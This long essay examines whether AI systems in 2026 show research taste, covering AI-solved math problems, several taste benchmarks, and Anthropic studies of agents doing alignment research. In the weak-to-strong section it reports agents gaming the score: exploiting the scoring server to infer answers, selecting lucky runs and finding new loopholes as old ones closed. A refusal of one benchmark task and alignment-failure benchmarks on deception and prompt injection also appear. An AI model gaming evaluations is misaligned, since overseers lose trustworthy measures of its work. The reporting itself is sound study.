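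Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems per result, so if the failed attempts took equally long, it used about 32 hours of computation for each success. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure.

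Predicting which problems are solvable matters less when each attempt takes so few resources. Polanyi thought scientists needed to find problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, and a mathematician who may spend years on one problem has to judge this carefully. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and see which ones it could solve.

Knowing which problems are solvable still has some value. After the August announcement, Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Fable, which was already publicly available, and had solutions to five within a day. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to a result is often just "asking the right question and letting the model cook". Marcus wondered whether OpenAI's real advance was finding out which problems could be attacked this way.

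Even when attempting a problem takes little effort, someone must judge whether it is worth solving. OpenAI could leave most of that judgment to the mathematicians who had written the problems down. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the method as finding an open problem that a well-regarded mathematician liked enough to publicize, pasting it into a model and adding some encouragement. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". The website Left to Solve now offers AI agents 57,410 open problems.

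The special cases may have involved a little more choice, since the model or its users had to settle for solving part of a problem and decide which part was worth publishing.

### Counting the famous problems

To check whether the many recent results were mostly minor, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is 64 a year, compared with less than one a year before. The previous record for a single year was four.

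The same analysis tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample needs only one object with the right properties, which a computer might find by brute force, while a general proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, close to the share in OpenAI's October release. They made up a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI doesn't seem to rely on them more than people do. Some counterexamples also take more than brute force; the unit distance result, for example, used number theory.

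Counting mentions is a sensible way to measure fame without asking anyone's opinion, but mentions take years to accumulate, so even a very good question that a model posed last month could not be in the top 100. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses existing problem lists, such as those of David Hilbert and Ben Green, and calls the rate at which people solve them a crude measure of progress. Such lists measure how well a field answers its old questions. Shannon's 1948 paper would have scored poorly because nobody had asked for the capacity of a noisy channel in a form that a theorem could settle.

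### New questions and new theory

When OpenAI announced its August results, its researcher Noam Brown said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". He also said it had failed on some other major problems. That changed within months, but it is less clear whether his remark about branches and conjectures still holds.

The most direct evidence that AI can do more than work through a list of problems someone else has compiled comes from FAR, an AI system described in *Cette IA fouille des milliers d'articles pour trouver et résoudre des problèmes* (Adrien, 2026). FAR does not always need users to give it a specific problem. It searched thousands of mathematics papers for problems to solve, and 77 of its results looked promising enough for researchers to examine. This is a kind of problem choice, but FAR started from questions that the existing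 literature suggested, and people still had to judge which results mattered. The program AM was already producing conjectures in the 1970s, so the hard part is producing ones that mathematicians want to work on.

AI proofs also contain new theory. One of the October papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend this result to fractions by defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, but nobody could. The model found a proof that avoids this step and relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Planning a proof like this requires asking good intermediate questions, but the goal was fixed from the start, and those questions could be judged by whether they helped reach it.

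Some of the creativity is in seeing where an old method applies. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, who had developed an unusual technique for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The technique was in published papers, but no person had connected it to either problem. Polanyi described how each scientist can judge only a small part of science, and a model that has read every specialty can make up for that limit.

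In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction, and Claude did much of the rest, including some of the boldest steps. Alpöge had planned since his student days to attack the hypothesis. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then went far beyond what he could have done. For a sum of length *X*, for instance, it suggested chaining together √*X* copies of a construction called a theta lift, a step that Alpöge expected would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

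Alpöge also credits the taste of people at OpenAI. Their October release included an argument about Siegel zeros (hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis) even though another argument gave a strictly stronger result. Alpöge recognized the weaker argument as an incomplete version of a method that had worked for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. His own proof builds on that method and supplies the one missing ingredient. Anyone who ranked the October papers only by the strength of their theorems would have had no reason to keep the weaker argument.

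### What others have built on the results

Researchers built on the mathematical results of 2026 almost at once, whereas they had taken little of the work of earlier AI systems further. People substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

Adding any two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, or doubling one, gives seven different totals, while multiplying any two, or squaring one, gives nine different products. Erdős predicted that a large set must always have either very many sums or very many products. Bloom and his colleagues found sets of real numbers for which the numbers of sums and products both grow more slowly than he predicted. Here an AI result gave people a method for their next piece of work, as the phage course and Shannon's theorem had done.

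Models have built on one another's results too. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zeta function. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the release if they understood them.

Mathematicians may take a while to understand the new proofs. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had spent years on a problem about quantum games. Astra solved it in August, starting from where his 2016 paper left off. Mowshowitz quotes Yuen's first reaction, which was that he might check the calculations in an afternoon but still not know why anyone would have thought of this approach. Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on the Lean files for some essential steps. A shortened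 version of the proof appeared within five days, so the rest may soon become easier to follow.

Notes on a talk by the mathematician Terence Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, record his complaint that AI proofs do not point out the key new idea or suggest new questions to study. He adds that better prompting could fix some of this, and that people have not had to focus on it. Nearly all the famous AI results came from prompts that asked for a solution. Few people seem to have asked models for interesting conjectures, so the lack of them is only weak evidence that models cannot produce them.

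### Who decides what matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that choosing what to value will remain a human job however good the models become. In the past, he explains, a theorem's difficulty was mostly enough to make it important, so mathematicians could judge work by whether it overcame a famous obstacle and avoid arguing openly about taste. Now that machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, mathematicians have to decide directly which questions are worth asking.

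He thinks they should be comfortable moving the goalposts. Most theorems have no practical use, so their significance comes from the value people give them. If someone found a cheap way to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they lowered its price. Models can help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

One reply is that machines can learn taste. Mowshowitz expects AI to surpass mathematicians in taste and everything else, but he gives no argument. A better reason to think machines can learn taste is that models can learn from examples without explicit rules, and mathematicians have left an enormous record of what they found interesting. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) already has language models rank problems by importance, comparing two at a time. The October release included results on 90 of the list's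 500 problems. But the models consider a problem's fame, among other things, so the ranking may largely repeat mathematicians' existing judgments. Benchmarks of research taste test models more directly.

Braverman could accept all this, because his claim is about who has authority. A model that perfectly predicted which problems mathematicians would value would still be predicting their values, and they could change their minds. But an argument about authority does little to show that people must choose the problems in practice. A department could let a model pick every research question and keep the right to overrule it. If the department hardly ever used that right, the model would effectively be choosing the problems.

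His argument also gives too little weight to the ways one theorem can be more useful than another. Shannon justified his definition of information by what it led to. A model could similarly learn to look for questions whose answers help solve many others, whatever the questions' reputation, though somebody would still have to decide which of those other problems count. The community has less say in a practical subject, because if researchers misjudge which flaws in an AI system are dangerous, changing what they value will not make the system safer.

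Mathematicians also disagree about what they value. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his identities. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, considers theorems and proofs a residue of mathematics and human understanding its real product. By that standard, an open problem could be worth keeping for students even after a model has solved it.

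Braverman adds that a community can judge its subject credibly only if many of its members still do the work. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

Yuen says his years of struggling with the quantum problem taught him a lot of mathematics. If mathematicians acquire taste partly through such work, as Polanyi thought, they may have less of it once models do most of the solving. There may be other ways to learn. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, simplifies and generalizes the proofs that models give him.

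## Tests of research taste in AI models

People chose nearly all the mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026, so those results are weak evidence that AI has research taste. Several benchmarks from the same year test it more directly. Each needs a way to decide which choices are good, such as the outcome of an experiment, the preferences of experts, or the work that researchers later publish and cite. Models have overtaken experts at improving a measured result, but their record is mixed when people have to judge which choices are good.

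### Designing experiments towards a known goal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. Their definition of research taste includes choosing problems, but the benchmark covers only experimental design and interpretation.

Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI coder, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The model being tested then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing time or five days have passed. It can see its solutions' scores on one set of data, but its final result depends on a held-out test.

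Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The measure of taste is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it.

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and ¼ on another average to 1.

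The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven tasks, having refused one. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Models have recently become much faster at reaching a given score, but when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores, they found that these had kept improving at the old rate.

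These results may measure only skill at optimizing a metric, which is one part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried these versions and might also have done worse on them. Even in these versions, someone other than the model had chosen the problem and decided what counted as success.

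The solutions were also not very original. Another AI model classified 540 of the models' final solutions and about 1,600 of their other experiments, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed part of one. A fixed task with 40 hours of computing may give anyone little reason to invent a new method, so the lack of originality is not a weakness specific to the models.

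The experts were better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Luria had taken a similar precaution when he sampled one culture ten times. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake noise for progress.

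A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark. The best models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score will stay the same and the limit set by random variation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI test for biology. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model can't have read the answers.

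### Agreement with safety researchers

Proposals for alignment research usually have no score to improve, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

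Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how often a rater's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Rater's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
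| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. The increase to 68% came from counting only the judgments in which raters were strongly confident after talking to a colleague. That group contains just 65 comparisons, so its rise from 59% could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores from the confident rater differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. These pairs are unusually clear cases, and on a typical pair there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

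Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. In 23% they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress.

The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error of that figure is

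√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. There is also some luck in being the best of many. If 19 models had all guessed independently, the highest score would typically have been about 60% too.

Other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

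Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this benchmark. The benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably, because each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 did relatively little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might have agreed more with a panel that had spent a day on each proposal.

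All these proposals were for empirical research. Conceptual alignment research is even harder to score. Baig and colleagues cite two 2026 projects related to this problem: Anthropic's conceptual reasoning index and a dataset of conceptual arguments that experts rated. The dataset uses expert ratings because nobody can look up which arguments are right.

### Matching what a community publishes next

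Zhong and colleagues used researchers' later work as the standard, rather than their opinions. For their benchmark, IdeaTaste, they had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to the end of 2025. They then compared these proposals with the papers that people published between January and August 2026. The benchmark covered two established areas, machine learning systems and code generation, and two emerging ones, automated research and world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change).

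One comparison looks at references. If *A* and *B* are the sets of papers that two documents cite, their overlap is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

For example, if a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30 and they have 10 in common, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. Another measure compares the documents' ideas. A language model summarizes each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another model judges which of these match. Rare matches, such as two documents with the same plan, count for more than common ones.

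People do not score highly on these measures either. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers on machine learning systems with one another, the papers scored 20.8% on references and 13.6% on ideas. Across all four areas, the models averaged about 26% of the human score on references and 18% on ideas. Neither giving the models more information about the field nor letting them write up to 17 times as many proposals came close to closing the gap.

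The models came closest to the human level in automated research, the newest and smallest area, and did worst in the two established ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because a small field has fewer directions to choose from. The result doesn't mean that a model could have started the field, because automated research already had landmark papers that defined it, and people published more than 1,100 new papers on it in those eight months. Only a few laboratories were working on phage when Delbrück took it up.

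The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Researchers who published in 2026 could respond to recent results and conversations that the frozen literature did not include. Their ideas had also held up in at least some experiments, while the models' proposals were untested. People writing first-draft proposals from the same literature might also have scored well below the published papers. However, four of the models came out in 2026, and their training data may have included some of the papers they were meant to anticipate. Those four matched fewer ideas than the two older models, so a lack of recent information probably does not fully explain the models' lower scores.

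Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers, without knowing which were which, to check whether proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that everyone else had overlooked. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the AI proposals an average of 50 for expected success and the human papers 71. The proposals that matched no human paper scored 47.

This is some evidence that most of the unusual proposals were weak, but the reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the test was not very blind in practice. The reviewers also came from the research community whose choices the benchmark uses as its standard, so they may have shared its blind spots.

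### What training on citations and ratings rewards

Citations are an easier standard to collect, because they already exist for millions of papers. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on one way of training language models by how quickly they gathered citations. A model reads each paper's central idea, without the results, and chooses between the papers in pairs. The model's taste score is the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking. Another version of the *TastyBench* post uses its conclusion as the title, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, but one reader asked whether human researchers would do well on this test either.

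*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* goes further by training a model on citation counts. This can teach a model which published papers people will cite, but it leaves out projects that never produced a paper. For example, a model trained on the papers Foster and colleagues studied would favour projects on new chemicals because they attract more citations. It would never learn how often such projects fail, so it could still be bad at deciding whether to start a risky one.

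How long a test waits before counting citations also matters. *Proof of Time* gives most models evidence from up to January 2025 and scores their predictions against citations, awards and other outcomes from November 2025. Ten months is long enough to find out whether a paper is popular, but by Polanyi's account physicists took eleven years to finally accept quantum theory. Training on early citations therefore rewards ideas that an existing community can use immediately.

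Training on expert ratings can include unpublished ideas and doesn't require waiting for citations. But it can also teach a model the habits of particular raters. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, only some improved. The models' explanations suggested that they often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a given researcher liked.

One proposed use of the benchmark is to check whether training has improved a model's research judgment. But with 92 pairs, a real improvement of five points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

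### Are models better at designing studies than choosing questions?

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist who was one of Hall's advisors. The models were given summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste.

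Doctoral students and AI models then compared pairs of proposals without knowing who had written them. For each pair, they judged which proposal's design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach people more about something important in American politics.

The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. They had started to look for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident creates groups that researchers can fairly compare. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 93% win rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's designs. No OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons on the choice of research question, and only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder there.

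The models had an advantage on design because Snyder wrote many of these papers decades ago, and the models could use methods that became common later. The graders judged only written plans, so the results do not show whether the studies would work.

The evidence about questions is weaker still, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which ones were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person came up with it, in which case AI would have no clear target. But if all the graders had chosen at random, each model would have won about half its comparisons. The OpenAI models all won less than half, so at least some graders probably had similar preferences, though those graders may have been the AI ones.

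By contrast, IdeaTaste (Zhong and colleagues) found that models matched the problems in human papers far more often than they matched the approaches. The table shows the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match for each part of the idea when the models received a topic.

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
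| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Much of this difference also appears among human papers, which match one another more often on problems than on approaches because two people can easily work on the same problem in different ways. DeepSeek's matches still decline from problems to plans when measured relative to the human level. But Llama's matches stay at roughly a third of the human level on every part across the four areas, so Llama is not clearly better at finding problems than at the other parts.

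Matching a human approach is also different from having a good one. In one example, the human paper and one AI proposal both called for retraining part of a model so that it would need to load less data. A second AI proposal would have left the model unchanged and predicted which data it would need. The benchmark counts only the first proposal as a match, although the second might work just as well. The reviewers' doubts about whether the AI proposals would succeed are better evidence of weak approaches than the failure to match.

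Models may also be better at writing research designs than at judging them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research plans taken from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Conference reviewers had rated the methods of 641 as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

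With an ordinary prompt, the average model approved 74% of the unsound plans. A stricter prompt reduced this to 19.9%, but the models then approved only 36.2% of the sound ones. The table shows what would get through each filter at these rates.

| Filter | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 458 | 641 | 42% |
| Ordinary prompt | 339 | 588 | 37% |
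| Stricter prompt | 91 | 232 | 28% |

The ordinary prompt is therefore little better than no filter, and the stricter one rejects almost two-thirds of the good work. The conference reviewers had seen the results as well as the plans, which might have affected their ratings. But when twelve researchers judged 327 of the plans without the results, the models still approved about 65% of those the researchers considered unsound.

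With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of the unsound plans, more than any other model tested. It missed subtler errors but could recognize obvious ones. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypotheses, it approved only one, compared with 77 before the change.

The evidence best supports the claim that the newest leading models are good at designing studies in subjects with clear standards for a good design. TasteVal's score provides such a standard, and political scientists broadly agree on what makes a natural experiment convincing. IdeaTaste and SoundnessBench do not contradict this, because they did not include the models that did best on the other two benchmarks. It is less certain that models are bad at choosing questions, because people disagree so much about which questions are good.

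### How the founders would have scored

Many people who started new fields would have done badly on these tests. If someone had run a version of IdeaTaste with the astronomical literature frozen at the end of 1933, a proposal to survey the sky by radio would have matched almost nothing that astronomers published next, because they ignored Jansky's discovery. Delbrück's 1935 paper on the gene would have scored poorly on early citations, since by his own account it appeared in a journal nobody read. A panel of experts could reasonably have rejected his phage project too.

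TasteVal would have been a poor test of Shannon's taste for a different reason. It rewards reaching a high score efficiently, even by unfashionable methods, but Shannon's contribution was to define a new score, the capacity of a channel.

A benchmark whose answers come from an existing community gives low scores to work that the community does not yet know how to value. Founders of new fields are likely to produce such work, since they often have to recruit a new community to pursue it. Their experimental designs might have scored better than their choice of problems. For example, a statistician in 1943 could have checked the logic of the fluctuation test without being interested in phage.

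A low score is still a poor way to identify a founder, because most proposals that experts reject deserve to be rejected. If one of 1,000 unfashionable proposals would start an important field, a model that rejected them all would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss that one. A model that accepted only that proposal would score 0.1 percentage points higher, a difference too small for a benchmark of 92 pairs to detect.

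One way to avoid this problem is to score proposals by what eventually worked. In a comment on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a reader suggested taking a model whose training ended just after researchers published a new defence against attacks on AI systems. The model would propose ways to beat the defence, and judges would compare these with the attack that later succeeded. This would reward a good idea even if experts disliked it at the time, though it could still miss a different attack that nobody tried. Running the same test on the phage group would require a capable model trained only on text from before 1938.

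## AI agents that do alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic published three studies in which AI agents did alignment research. In the two larger studies, the agents scored higher than human researchers. But people had chosen the problems and the scoring methods, so the results are better evidence of how well agents design experiments than of how well they choose problems.

### Fixing a fault from one example

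In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that starts from a single example of a model misbehaving, such as giving up a correct answer because a user disputes it. The agent guesses which features of the conversation caused the failure and writes variations to see how far the problem extends. For each guess, it generates 20 requests that should trigger the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones to check whether the model has become overcautious. It then trains the model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary data, adjusting the mixture over 30 rounds.

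On a separate test of sycophancy, this cut a small open model's failure rate from 68% to 42%, with little effect on its general ability. A second model lost its other skills so easily that A3 had to use ordinary data for 85% of the training, and that model's sycophancy fell much less. A3 mainly chose examples and settings for one standard training technique, while the later studies also let agents devise the technique.

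### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using judgments that are often worse than the systems' own. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a version of this problem that researchers can study now. A weak model takes the place of people and labels a set of examples, making some mistakes. A stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers measure how far it outperforms the weak model.

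In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student was about eight times the size of the teacher. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher).

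The strong ceiling is how well the student would do if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 1 means the student reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its teacher.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and they all shared a forum and a store of code. A server scored their predictions.

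Many of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another kept only examples whose labels were consistent with those of similar examples, judging similarity by the student's internal representation, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing them would have.

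The comparison with people favours the agents in two ways. The authors were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see their test score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. An agent that submits many versions will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck.

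The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some found patterns in the data that made the teacher unnecessary, some selected lucky training runs, and some used the scoring server to work out correct answers. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. Lenat had faced a similar problem with Eurisko.

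### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tried the two best methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not used in their search, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. These scores make it unlikely that luck explains most of its success. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's answers from before any training, which were much weaker for code.

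The researchers also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and adjusts the labels accordingly. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full post gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking Sonnet for its initial judgments was too crude. There is not yet evidence that the agents' work helps large models, though one failed test of a weaker method doesn't show that it is useless for them.

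### What happened without assigned directions

The researchers helped the team that reached 0.97 choose what to try by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others.

A second team of nine agents received no directions. They soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made much slower progress and finished with a PGR a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result.

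Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and measured their variety with Shannon's entropy. If nine agents each work on a different family, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is only 0.9 bits. Wen and colleagues call the fall in variety "entropy collapse", which the assigned directions prevented.

In earlier trials, the agents performed worse when given more detailed guidance. When Claude wrote many specific ideas in advance, a lot of them were variations on self-training, and others sounded sensible but did not work. The agents wasted time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after a bad early result. A fixed workflow also hurt performance because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had checked an idea's main assumption with a small test. These were development runs, which the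 team did not repeat at full scale.

### Ten measurable failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each attempt trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed:

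*c* = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 0.43. If it closes 90% on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, its score is zero, although the ordinary average would be 0.6. Agents therefore had to improve the model's results on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

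The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The table shows the seven failures for which people also proposed methods, with the times given by Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
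| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

Reward hacking here means exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of doing what the user wants, and prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data. The remaining failures were privacy violation (57%), hallucination (40%) and concealing uncertainty (39%).

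For each failure, the researchers withheld one further benchmark from the agents. On all ten of these held-out benchmarks, the top method on the agents' leaderboard outperformed the untrained model. The researchers then used the held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for each failure for more testing. The improvements persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the responses. The methods reduced the target behaviour in nearly all of these audits.

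However, a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour in an audit. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. Scores on prompt injection also improved little between the middle and the top. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they do not treat this as a firm result. The pattern suggests that much of the later competition on the leaderboard may have raised the benchmark score more than it improved the model's behaviour.

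The capability check was also quite lenient, because it could rule out a collapse in ability but not a noticeable decline. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because those drops were within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts.

In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The two percentages are not equivalent, because Sonnet targeted the same ten failures that the test measured, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more.

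### How fair was the comparison with people?

The human ideas came from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each of 30 written proposals, which the team then implemented. The researchers could not revise their methods in response to results.

This is a serious disadvantage when the score is a geometric mean, because failing to improve on even one benchmark makes the whole score zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. An agent whose first attempt failed this way could try again half an hour later.

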